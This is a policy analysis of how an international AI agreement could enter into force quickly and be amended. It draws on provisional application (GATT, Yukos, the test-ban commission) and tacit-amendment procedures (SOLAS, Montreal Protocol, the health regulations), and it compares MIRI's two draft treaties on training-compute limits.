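For AI, this argument would cover some useful commitments. A president could promise to share information that the government already holds, keep a hotline open, or maintain export controls on advanced chips under existing law. Existing law may also support some duties on companies. In October 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. But Donald Trump revoked the order 15 months later, in January 2025. If an international promise had rested on that order, the United States would have had to replace the order by then or breach the promise.

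A ban on training runs above a certain size would be much harder to base on existing law, as would a right for international inspectors to enter a company's building and examine its records and trade secrets. A company would probably sue, and it could cite the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that Harry Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills, even though he said he needed steel for the Korean War. In a concurring opinion that courts still use, one justice wrote that the president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

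The US Senate's approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention was not enough by itself to put the treaty's inspections into practice. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law governing inspections of American chemical companies until October 1998.

A president could probably enter an AI agreement on information sharing without Congress, but one that limits training or requires access to private data centres would almost certainly need legislation. A sole executive agreement would therefore save less time, because the most important duties would have to wait for Congress anyway. A constitutional treaty with such duties could need the votes of 67 senators and then a separate law passed by both houses, while a congressional-executive agreement could combine approval and the new rules in one bill.

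Scholars disagree about whether the Constitution permits a congressional-executive agreement on AI. Some regard such agreements as a complete alternative to treaties. Laurence Tribe argues that significant agreements must go through the Senate's treaty procedure. John Yoo argues that arms control agreements must, but he accepts ordinary legislation for agreements on international commerce. A limit on AI training could fit either of Yoo's categories, since it would regulate companies selling a product and might also restrain a military technology. Drafters who want to use the quicker route would do well to write the agreement mainly as rules for companies and chips, and leave weapons to a separate treaty.

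The bill would also make the commitment harder to undo. A later president might withdraw from the agreement but could not repeal the law, so the limits on American companies would remain until Congress removed them, unless the law applied them only while the United States was a member. The president could still enforce the limits weakly, and other countries would then have to decide whether to keep their own.

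## Applying a treaty before it is in force

States can agree to carry out a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force. Lawyers call this provisional application. A government that signs definitively commits its country fully on the day it signs. With provisional application, a government can start carrying out its duties while parliament is still considering the treaty, and stop if parliament rejects it.

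Applying a treaty before it is in force can shorten two of the four periods of delay: ratification at home and the wait for enough other countries to ratify. It does not shorten the time spent reaching agreement.

### What Article 25 allows

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states apply a treaty provisionally if the treaty provides for this or if they have agreed to it in some other way. A state can stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, unless they have agreed on a different exit rule. The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, expands on these rules in 12 guidelines. The guide is not binding, but most of it describes existing law.

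Provisional application starts with an agreement among the states concerned, usually in a clause of the treaty. The clause may require every signatory to apply the treaty, or let each one opt in or out. If the treaty has no such clause, states can sign a separate agreement or adopt a resolution. In 2002, for example, Caribbean governments wanted to open a shared climate change centre, but its founding agreement needed seven ratifications. They signed a short protocol that applied the agreement provisionally. A single state can also declare that it will apply a treaty provisionally, but the Commission thinks the others must expressly accept the declaration.

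The agreement also sets the date when provisional application starts, such as the day of signature or the day a state notifies the depositary. If the treaty later enters into force for some states, the others can keep applying it provisionally until they ratify.

Provisional application is legally binding unless the states agree otherwise. A government must carry out its duties in good faith, and if it breaches them it is responsible to the other states, much as it would be under a treaty in force. The International Law Commission does not equate provisional application with entry into force, because some rules of treaty law do not apply to it and it is not meant to create all the rights and duties of full membership.

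States can also choose which parts of a treaty to apply early. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) includes an annex of sample clauses. Under the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, a state could declare when it signed that it would provisionally apply Articles 6 and 7, which ban some arms transfers and require governments to assess the risks of others. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions has a similar clause for its main ban, but a state can use it only when it ratifies or accedes, so the clause shortens the wait for entry into force but not the wait for parliamentary approval.

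Provisional application normally ends when the treaty enters into force for the state. A state can also end it by giving notice, and the default rule sets no minimum notice period. The Commission considered adding one but decided against it because it wanted to keep the arrangement flexible and found too little practice to rely on. Ending provisional application by notice does not cancel rights and duties that have already arisen.

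National law matters mostly before a state agrees to apply a treaty provisionally, because afterwards the state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach. It also usually cannot get out of the agreement by arguing that its minister lacked authority, unless the minister plainly violated a national rule of fundamental importance. But states can write limits based on national law into the agreement itself. For example, several free trade agreements let a government apply them provisionally only if its constitution permits.

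The Commission notes that most treaties that states have applied provisionally are bilateral. States have applied worldwide treaties provisionally less often, with varying results.

### A trade agreement that stayed provisional for 47 years

In October 1947, 23 countries concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which cut tariffs and set rules for trade. They meant it as an interim agreement until they could create an International Trade Organization. Eight governments, including those of the United States, Britain and France, signed a protocol to apply the GATT provisionally from 1 January 1948, and the others soon followed.

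The GATT's Protocol of Provisional Application required governments to apply the tariff cuts in full, but most of the other rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. This let them start without asking their parliaments to change those laws. Congress had authorised President Harry Truman to cut tariffs, for example, but not to rewrite American trade law. A government could also leave the protocol on 60 days' notice, rather than the six months required by the GATT itself.

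Congress never approved the International Trade Organization, and Truman's administration gave up on it in 1950. States kept applying the GATT provisionally until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. By then the GATT had 128 members and had been the basis for eight rounds of trade negotiations.

The exception for existing laws also lasted far longer than planned. The GATT allowed a country to put extra duties on subsidised imports only if they harmed its own industry. An older American law had no such test for most goods, and the exception let the United States keep applying it until 1979. A similar exception in an AI treaty would probably protect existing laws on trade secrets and private property, the laws most likely to keep inspectors out of a data centre.

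The GATT is the best evidence that provisional application can support serious cooperation for decades. But its members gained from trade every year and could retaliate against a country that raised its tariffs. Governments that restrict their own AI companies would get a less visible benefit, and might find it harder to tell whether others were cheating.

### Syria and Iran

On 21 August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria. On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention would bind Syria only after 30 days, but the Syrian government declared that it would apply the convention immediately.

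In 2013 Syria declared that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, although the convention has no clause on provisional application and its negotiators never discussed one. The head of the organisation that enforces the convention passed the declaration on to the member states, and none objected. The International Law Commission uses this as its example of a state offering to apply a treaty by declaration. The example is awkward because the commission's own guideline requires other states to accept such an offer expressly, so their silence is not enough. The organisation's executive council did come close to express acceptance on 27 September, when it adopted a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons that took note of the declaration.

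Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the convention took effect for Syria. By the end of the month, Syria had disabled the equipment at its declared production sites, and the last of its declared chemicals left the country in June 2014. But the declaration was incomplete, and international investigators later found that Syrian government forces had used sarin and chlorine again. Provisional application saved a few weeks in an emergency, though the threat of force and a Security Council resolution probably did more to make Syria cooperate.

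Iran has twice applied a treaty provisionally and then stopped. In December 2003 it signed the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at shorter notice, and agreed to act as if the protocol were in force. It stopped in February 2006, after the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Iran began again in January 2016 under its nuclear deal with six world powers. The United States left that deal in 2018, and in December 2020 the Iranian parliament passed a law to end the extra inspections unless other countries lifted sanctions. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 and had still not ratified it.

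Inspectors therefore had wider access for a little over seven years in total. If the other powers had insisted on ratification first, the inspectors might never have had it. But Iran withdrew the access twice, each time during a dispute, when other governments most wanted to know what it was doing. An AI agreement that relied on provisional inspections would have the same weakness.

### The EU's trade agreement with Britain

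The EU and Britain finished negotiating their trade agreement on 24 December 2020, a week before Britain was due to leave the EU's single market. Without an agreement, both sides would have begun charging tariffs on 1 January, but the European Parliament did not have time to examine the text, which was more than a thousand pages long, by then. So the two sides signed the agreement on 30 December and applied it provisionally from 1 January.

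They had planned to stop on 28 February but extended the period to 30 April, as the International Law Commission records. The European Parliament gave its consent in late April, by 660 votes to 5 with 32 abstentions, and the agreement entered into force on 1 May. This case is close to ideal, with a short period, a fixed end and then full approval. Even so, members of the European Parliament were voting on an agreement that companies had been using for four months, and rejecting it would have caused far more disruption than rejecting one that nobody had used yet.

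### Russia and the Energy Charter Treaty

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investors in the energy industry. Article 45 required each signatory to apply the whole treaty provisionally, as far as this was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". A state could opt out by making a declaration when it signed. Russia signed on 17 December 1994 without making one. In August 1996 its government asked the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, to ratify the treaty, but Russia never ratified it.

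Yukos was then Russia's largest private oil company. In 2003 the authorities arrested its best-known owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a critic of Vladimir Putin. They also demanded more than $24 billion in taxes, which the company could not pay. In December 2004 they auctioned its main production business for $9.37 billion, and the state oil company Rosneft soon owned it. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006. The High Court's *Hulley Enterprises Limited v The Russian Federation* (2026) gives this history in detail.

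Three companies from Cyprus and the Isle of Man, which together had owned about 60 per cent of Yukos, claimed that Russia had seized their investment. Article 26 of the Energy Charter Treaty lets an investor take such a claim to international arbitrators. The arbitrators could hear the claims only if Russia had to apply Article 26 provisionally, so the case depended on what Article 45 meant. The arbitrators and two Dutch courts each read it differently.

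| Who decided | The question they asked about Russian law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators, 2009 | Does it forbid provisional application of treaties altogether? | Russia must arbitrate |
| Hague District Court, 2016 | Does it conflict with this article, or provide no basis for it? | Russia need not arbitrate |
| Hague Court of Appeal, 2020 | Does it rule out provisional application for this type of article? | Russia must arbitrate |

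The arbitrators accepted the case in 2009 and ruled in July 2014 that Russia had used taxes to bankrupt Yukos, take its assets and remove Khodorkovsky as a political opponent. They ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion, after reducing the damages by a quarter because Yukos had committed some tax fraud. The District Court cancelled the award in 2016, and the Court of Appeal restored it in 2020.

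Russia then appealed to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021), which rejected its reading of Article 45. Russia argued that the words "not inconsistent" mean that its own law must already provide for the same kind of arbitration. The court held that they mean only that the treaty and national law must not conflict. It reasoned that provisional application would have no practical effect under Russia's reading, because investors would get only the rights they already had.

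The Supreme Court found the Court of Appeal's reading correct "for the time being" but did not settle the clause's exact meaning, which remains uncertain. It did not need to, because the Court of Appeal had also found that Russian investment laws of 1991 and 1999 expressly allowed such arbitration. *Supreme Court confirms Tribunal's jurisdiction in Yukos case* (Meerdink, 2021), a summary by the shareholders' law firm, also calls the interpretation preliminary.

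In August 2009, Russia gave notice that it would not become a party to the Energy Charter Treaty. This did not shield it from the Yukos claims, because the events at Yukos had happened while it was still provisionally applying the treaty. The treaty also protects investments made during provisional application for another 20 years after a state stops applying it.

The Dutch courts then rejected Russia's remaining claim, that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration. On 17 October 2025, the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal and called its ruling "a definitive end" to the case, according to AP (2025).

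This settled whether the award was valid, but the shareholders are still trying to collect the money. In London, the High Court ruled on 2 March 2026 that they could enforce the damages, though not yet the legal costs. Russia has appealed. The Court of Appeal has ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*.

American courts have not yet accepted that Russia agreed to arbitrate. In August 2025, the D.C. Circuit overturned a ruling for the shareholders because the lower court had followed the arbitrators on this question (*Hulley Enterprises Ltd. v. Russian Federation*, 2025). It told the lower court to decide for itself whether applying the arbitration clause provisionally was compatible with Russian law, and to consider whether the Dutch judgments had already settled that issue.

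The lower court has since put the case on hold (Dreid, *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*, 9 November 2026), apparently because a parallel appeal raises the same issue (Simson, *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*, 2026). That appeal probably concerns a separate claim by Yukos Capital, in which the US government urged the appeals court to examine closely a Russian court's finding that the arbitration agreement was invalid (Simson, *DOJ Hints Russian Court Ruling May Not Stop $5B Award*, July 2026).

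Provisional application can create a large legal debt without making a government pay it. With interest, the award against Russia is now worth more than $65 billion, but the Yukos shareholders have recovered only about $1.9 million, mostly by selling vodka trademarks, according to The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026). Almost 32 years after Russia signed the treaty, judges are still deciding how far that signature bound the country.

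Much of the trouble came from one vague exception. The articles Russia had to apply depended on Russian law, so nobody could identify them from the treaty alone, and foreign judges had to interpret that law years later. Drafters of an AI agreement could instead list the articles that apply provisionally. Each government would declare when it signed which of those articles its law did not allow it to apply, and would have to apply the rest.

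### A monitoring system without a treaty in force

Some of the work done before a treaty is in force requires an organisation more than a set of duties. The IAEA's Preparatory Commission spent nine months drafting budgets and rules. The Preparatory Commission for the test-ban treaty has existed for 30 years because the treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force. Its authority comes from a resolution that the signatories adopted on 19 November 1996. They have never applied the treaty provisionally.

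States had a good reason to start early, because the treaty requires a system for detecting nuclear tests to be ready on the day it enters into force, and hundreds of stations take years to build. The plan calls for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world, and about nine-tenths of them are finished. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, or traces of radioactive material.

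The stations send their data to Vienna, where the commission's staff analyse it and share it with the signatories. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. It also supplies data to tsunami warning centres, which gives governments another reason to pay for it. The commission costs its members roughly $130 million a year.

But the commission cannot order an inspection of a suspected test site. Under the treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve one, and neither the council nor the right to inspect will exist until the treaty is in force. The commission has trained inspectors and held practice inspections, including a large exercise in Jordan in 2014, but no country has to admit them. In 2001 the United States stopped paying for the work on inspections but continued to support the monitoring stations.

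The commission also cannot make the ban binding. Countries that have only signed the treaty must avoid defeating its purpose, and those that never signed, such as North Korea, do not have even that obligation. Other governments can respond when a test is detected, but under the treaty they can only express disapproval.

A similar body for AI could test devices for tracing chips and open a channel for incident reports while states were still ratifying. Without access to sites, it would probably learn less than the test-ban commission does, because stations in other countries can detect the shock waves from a nuclear explosion, while a training run leaves few traces outside the data centre besides its electricity use and heat.

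### Bypassing parliaments

The main objection to provisional application is that a government can put a treaty into effect before the legislature has approved it. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Setting the Stage for the Final Yukos Setting Aside Verdict* (2021), the Advocate-General who advised the Dutch Supreme Court in the Yukos case noted that provisional application clauses bring forward a treaty's benefits, but that critics see them as a threat to the separation of powers. The International Law Commission insists that provisional application is not a way to bypass domestic procedures, but governments have sometimes used it that way.

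The US Congress never voted to approve the GATT as a whole, and for years it included statements in trade laws that it was neither approving nor disapproving the agreement. In December 2020 the British Parliament took a single day to pass the law carrying out the UK's trade agreement with the EU. The EU has applied most of its trade agreement with Canada since September 2017. Cyprus's parliament voted against it in 2020, but the EU continued to apply it because the Cypriot government never gave formal notice that Cyprus would not ratify.

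Drafters can reduce the problem by giving parliaments notice. A treaty could require each government to publish the text and lay it before its legislature for, say, 30 sitting days before applying it provisionally. If the legislature objected, the government could not go ahead. This would delay the start by a few months, but legislators could vote before companies and officials had adapted to the treaty.

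A notice rule needs to specify what happens if a government misses the deadline. Russian law gives the government six months to submit a provisionally applied treaty to the Duma. The government submitted the Energy Charter Treaty 20 months after signing it, but the Dutch Court of Appeal held that the six-month rule did not limit provisional application. An AI agreement could avoid this result by stating that provisional application ends automatically if a government misses the deadline.

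Drafters can also limit provisional application to articles that a government could carry out under existing law. For example, a parliament loses little if ministers share information they already hold and may lawfully share. This limit answers most of the democratic objection to applying modest duties provisionally, but it does not help with duties that require a new law, because the legislature has to act on those anyway.

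### Leaving too easily

A second objection is that other states cannot rely on a partner that may leave at any moment. Iran, for example, stopped applying the Additional Protocol twice. A government might also threaten to leave early to win concessions on something else.

States can agree on a notice period, and the Commission thinks they should give enough notice when a treaty sets up institutions. They can also agree that some duties continue after a state leaves. In an AI agreement, for example, a departing state could still have to protect confidential information that others had given it. But a government will hesitate to start early if it cannot stop quickly. A six-month notice period would probably deter few governments from accepting a duty to report incidents early, but it might deter many from accepting a limit on training.

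States can leave most treaties even after ratifying them, and the Chernobyl notification convention requires only a year's notice. Provisional application is easier to leave, but it should be compared with what the state would otherwise do in the years before the treaty is in force, which is often nothing.

### Why ratify at all?

Governments may also lose interest in ratifying once provisional application has given them most of what they wanted. The GATT may be an example, although American opposition to the proposed trade organisation explains much of the delay. The Commission mentions commodity agreements that never entered into force but that states kept applying provisionally even after the planned end date. Ten of the EU's 27 member states had still not ratified the trade agreement with Canada eight years after provisional application began.

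Provisional application can sometimes encourage a reluctant state to ratify. In 2004 the Council of Europe adopted a reform to help the European Court of Human Rights deal with a huge backlog of cases. The reform needed ratification by every member state, and Russia held out. In May 2009 the members agreed that willing states could apply the most useful parts provisionally, and ten did so. Russia ratified in February 2010. Other governments had also offered Russia assurances about how the reform would work, so provisional application may not have caused the change. But it reduced Russia's power to hold up the reform for everyone else.

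A time limit is the usual safeguard, and the EU's agreement with Britain shows how such a limit can keep legislators and officials to a timetable. The limit has to be credible, because governments can extend it, as they did repeatedly for the 1994 agreement on tropical timber. Even enforcing the limit does not guarantee ratification. The United States lost its seat at the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, when its provisional membership expired in November 1998, and it has still not joined the Law of the Sea Convention.

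An AI agreement could also reserve some benefits for full members. A state applying it provisionally could exchange incident reports and attend meetings, but only full members could vote on standards or receive the most detailed technical help. The state's government would still have something to gain by taking the treaty to parliament.

### Which duties in an AI agreement could start early

A duty is suitable for provisional application if a government can perform it under existing law and if another state's later withdrawal would do little harm. The table applies these two tests to duties that an AI agreement might contain.

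| Duty | Start provisionally? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an official whom other governments can call at any hour | Yes | Needs no new law and costs almost nothing |
| Reporting serious AI incidents known to the government | Yes | Useful even if some states stay out |
| Declaring large data centres | Usually | Some governments need new powers to collect the information |
| Paying for an interim body | Partly | Legislatures usually control the money |
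| Admitting inspectors to private data centres | Only after a national law | Companies could challenge the inspectors in court |
| Limiting the size of training runs | Rarely | A rival could leave and gain a lead |
| Destroying chips or handing over a model | No | A state cannot undo it if the treaty fails |
| Letting private companies sue governments before arbitrators | No | A short trial period could create claims that last for decades |

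Incident reporting is the clearest case for provisional application, because a warning helps the countries that receive it even if the treaty never enters into force. Provisional application would turn a voluntary promise to report, like those many governments made after Chernobyl, into a legal duty.

Declarations are harder to apply early because they reveal information about the state that makes them. A government might refuse to list its data centres if it expected a rival to read the list and then withdraw. Drafters could ask only for broad figures at first, such as total computing power by region, and leave exact locations until the treaty is in force. States could also exchange their declarations on the same day so that none had to go first.

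Limits on training are poorly suited to provisional application in normal times, because a country that leaves early may gain a lead that its rivals can't close. They might work as a short emergency measure among the few countries able to carry out the largest runs, if each could check that the others had stopped. A three-month pause would resemble Syria's 30 days of provisional application more than the GATT's 47 years. Each government would still need legal power over its companies from the first day.

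The imaginary state of Arvenia shows how much time provisional application could save. Arvenia signed its AI treaty in December 2032, and the treaty entered into force in September 2035. With provisional application from signature, it could have begun declaring its data centres 33 months earlier, provided that its government already had the power to collect the information. Its parliament passed the inspection law in February 2034, so inspections could legally have started 19 months before the treaty took effect. But in the original timetable the agency began hiring inspectors only in September 2035, so Arvenia would have needed an interim body to train them while other countries were still ratifying.

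## Changing the rules without a new ratification

A treaty that states join quickly can still be slow to change. If the main text sets the limit on training runs, lowering that limit normally means amending the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment binds only the members that accept it, so each government may have to seek its parliament's approval again.

Shipping regulators had this problem with the convention on the safety of life at sea (SOLAS), which is overseen by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version between 1966 and 1973. Each set needed acceptance by a large share of the members, usually two-thirds in treaties of that time, and none got enough, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Amending such a treaty normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force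 had, because the membership kept growing. In 1974 governments adopted a new convention that included all the stalled amendments.

### Purposes in the text, numbers in an annex

The *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (1974) sets out the general duties and the procedures in only 13 articles. Nearly all the technical rules for ships are in a long annex, with chapters on subjects such as fire protection, lifeboats and radios. The annex is as binding as the articles, but states can amend most of it through a faster procedure.

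An AI treaty could use the same division. Its main text would contain the duty to keep training runs below a limit, the inspectors' rights and the voting rules. An annex would contain the limit itself, the method for counting calculations and the list of chips that need tracing. Parliaments would approve the purpose and the procedure once, and members could then update the annex.

The division needs care, because a number can matter more than the article it belongs to. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ calculations would affect only a few large companies, while a ban above 10²² would reach university laboratories. A parliament that approved "a limit" without knowing the number would therefore have had little say over whom the ban affects.

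### Ship safety rules: silence counts as consent

Members amend most of the SOLAS annex by tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds every member that does not object by a deadline. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) reprints the procedure in full.

IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All members of the convention can take part, even those outside IMO. Adoption needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least a third of all members must be present. The amendment then counts as accepted after two years, or another period of at least one year set by the committee, unless more than a third of members object in that time or the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. It enters into force six months after acceptance.

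IMO says rule changes usually take 18 to 24 months to come into force. A resolution on life-saving equipment, published by the UK government (2020), set 1 July 2015 as the date of acceptance and 1 January 2016 as the date of entry into force.

An amendment does not bind a state that objects to it, but other members no longer have to recognise the safety certificates of that state's ships on the matters the amendment covers. This could mean inspections and delays in foreign ports. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, during which the other members must keep accepting its certificates. A state that joins the convention later joins the amended version.

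The articles and the annex's first chapter, on general provisions, still need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of members, which can be slow. In November 1991, IMO members voted to write one of the agency's committees into its founding treaty. This housekeeping change took 17 years to enter into force, in December 2008 (IMO, 1991).

### The Montreal Protocol: a vote that binds everyone

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) goes further than SOLAS. Its members can adopt decisions called adjustments to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already controls, and no member can opt out of them.

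The secretariat sends out a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. Members must try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, as long as the majority includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. There is no period for objections afterwards. The adjustment binds every member six months after the depositary sends out notice, unless the decision sets another date. A state that loses the vote must comply or leave the protocol, which requires a year's notice.

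Members agreed the first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Most of the adjustments agreed on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). In both cases, this took about eight months. The 1987 text had required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals then common in fridges and aerosol cans, by the end of the 1990s. The adjustments of 1990 and 1992 changed this to an almost complete ban from January 1996 without any new ratifications.

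Members bargained over the voting rule itself. Originally, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the biggest users great influence. An amendment agreed in London and published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this requirement with the two separate majorities. An AI treaty would face the same choice. Weighting votes by computing power would reassure the United States, while separate majorities would protect countries that have few data centres but would still have to follow the rules.

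Adjustments cannot add new chemicals, which require an amendment that members must ratify. A United Nations notice shows that members used both procedures at their 1997 meeting. The adjustments took effect only six months after the notice, while an amendment requiring licences for trade in the chemicals entered into force in November 1999, and only for the states that had ratified it. When members adopted an amendment in 2016 to control HFCs, the gases that had replaced CFCs, the United States took six years to ratify it.

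### The health regulations: a deadline that was too short for some parliaments

The International Health Regulations require states to prepare for and report disease outbreaks. The World Health Assembly, the meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) members, can amend the regulations by a simple majority, though it adopted the 2024 amendments by consensus, on 1 June. The WHO notified governments on 19 September 2024, and they had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject the changes or enter reservations, as ministers told the UK Parliament. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most of the states that had not rejected them. For Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had rejected an earlier change to the timetable, the date was 19 September 2026. The separate Pandemic Agreement, which the assembly adopted in 2025, needs ratification before it can take effect, as the South Centre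 (2025), an organisation of developing countries, points out.

Eleven of the 196 members rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them, including Germany, did so because their parliaments had not yet approved the changes. Germany's constitution requires a law even for amendments that bind any state that does not reject them, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* (2025). The cabinet sent a bill forward only on 16 July 2025, three days before the deadline. The lower house later passed it, but the upper house also had to consent (German Federal Ministry of Health, *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*). All seven states plan to withdraw their rejections after their parliaments approve the amendments.

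The assembly had made such rejections more likely in 2022, when it cut the time for rejecting an amendment from 18 months to ten and the wait before it takes effect from two years to one. Treating silence as consent saves time only in countries whose constitutions allow it. Elsewhere, a short deadline can lead a government to reject a change it supports.

The American rejection was political. The United States had started the revision in January 2022 with a broad package of proposals, but under a new president it rejected the result a day before the deadline. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a statement from the US health department, wrongly claimed that the WHO would be able to order lockdowns. The WHO's emergency recommendations remain non-binding, as the German ministry notes. HHS also complained that the amendments would have bound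 the United States even though it was leaving the WHO. This was a fairer point, since simply missing the deadline would have been enough to bind it.

A state that rejects an amendment stays under the older rules, so different versions of the regulations now apply to different countries. The 2024 amendments let the WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", and it is unclear what that would mean for states that rejected the amendments. This inconsistency is tolerable for outbreak reports, but it would be much worse for a limit on AI training, because one large country still under the old limit could defeat the purpose of the new one.

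### Two versions of an AI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, has published two versions of a draft agreement. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), followed that November.

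Both versions ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Both also let the director-general of a technical body change that limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The director-general can also change the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of forbidden research. An emergency change lasts 30 days and then needs the approval of an executive council. The versions differ in who sits on the council and how it decides.

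In the web draft, the council has 15 members. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the treaty's members elect the other ten. If the council can't reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting can keep it. A meeting needs only ten members, so six votes could make a new limit permanent, in theory without a vote from the United States or China. Neither country seems likely to ratify a treaty that allows this.

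Changes to the web draft's main text are much harder because every member must accept them. If the council recommends a change, it counts as approved unless a member rejects it within 90 days. This resembles tacit acceptance, but a single rejection stops the change for everyone, whereas a SOLAS amendment goes ahead without the objector. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar 90-day rule for technical changes, but an objection only sends the proposal to a conference of all members, which can still adopt it.

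In the November 2025 paper, the council initially consists of the United States and China. Either can veto the technical body's decisions, and together they can amend any part of the agreement. Other members may suggest amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will respond faster if fewer governments have to agree to a change. They leave room for the council to grow, though MIRI's *Summary* adds that it might always consist of just these two countries.

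Both versions therefore have a political problem. The web draft gives many countries a say, but they can outvote the two whose cooperation matters most. The later paper protects those two from being outvoted, but no other country gets a vote.

### Lowering a training limit

Suppose that on 1 March 2031 inspectors learn of a method that trains equally capable models with a quarter of the calculations. To keep the same protection, members must lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²³ calculations. The table shows the earliest date the new limit could bind anyone under each procedure, if someone proposes it that day and every meeting takes place as soon as the rules allow.

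| Procedure | Earliest start | If the United States or China objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment | After enough states ratify | The old limit still applies to the objector |
| Ship safety rules | 1 March 2033 | The old limit still applies to the objector |
| Health regulations | 1 July 2032 | The old limit still applies to the objector |
| Montreal adjustment | 1 March 2032 | The objector must comply or leave |
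| MIRI web draft | 1 March 2031 | The council can outvote the objector |
| MIRI paper, November 2025 | 1 March 2031 | The old limit returns after 30 days |

Even the Montreal procedure is slow for this purpose. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete 10²² calculations in about a week. At that rate, 1,600 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ in about a week. A company with that many chips could complete about 50 runs at the old limit during a year's wait, and lowering the limit afterwards would not remove the models it had trained.

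MIRI's drafts also require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, so officials could refuse the dangerous ones even under the old limit. In the web draft, a run can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, while the later paper requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A fourfold advance might therefore be manageable without an emergency change. A hundredfold advance would not be, because a run of just under 10²², which needs no permission, could then produce a model as capable as one that previously required 10²⁴.

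The last row of the table shows a weakness in the consensus rule. If China wanted to keep the lower limit and the United States thought the danger exaggerated, the limit would go back up on the thirty-first day. Consensus does protect the agreement against pressure to weaken it, as Scher and colleagues argue, but it makes tightening the rules just as hard, and a limit left unchanged becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Drafters could instead let an emergency cut continue until the council votes to end it, though this would give one official a great deal of power. They should also settle whether the director-general can reissue an expired change, which both drafts leave open.

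None of these procedures helps if the inventor keeps the method secret. Rival developers could also infer from a sudden cut that an advance exists and roughly how large it is.

### Consent to rules that do not exist yet

The main objection to all these procedures is that they bind states to rules they never approved. The usual answer is that each state approved the procedure when it ratified the treaty. This answer is reasonable for rules about lifeboats, but weaker for a numerical limit that could close a country's largest AI companies, because the legislators who accepted the procedure could not have known what limit would result. The objection is strongest against the November 2025 paper, which gives most members no vote and no right to opt out. Both MIRI drafts also require a member that leaves to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

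An opt-out is the simplest safeguard, and it would suit rules on incident reports. Drafters can discourage objections by attaching consequences to them, as SOLAS does with certificates. For example, members could refuse to sell AI chips to a state that rejected the standard for tracing them. But the countries that a training limit most needs to cover would have the most reason to opt out of it, so a collective right to object would be safer for such limits. If a third of all members could cancel a change within 90 days, smaller countries would have some protection against a decision by the United States and China, and an emergency change could still apply during that period.

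Expiry dates also help, because anyone who wants to keep an emergency rule must defend it in public. Thirty days is long enough for a council to vote but far too short for most legislatures to pass a law. A treaty could let the council extend an emergency limit for perhaps a year and require the ordinary procedure after that. Governments that needed a new law would then have time to pass one, unlike Germany with the health regulations.

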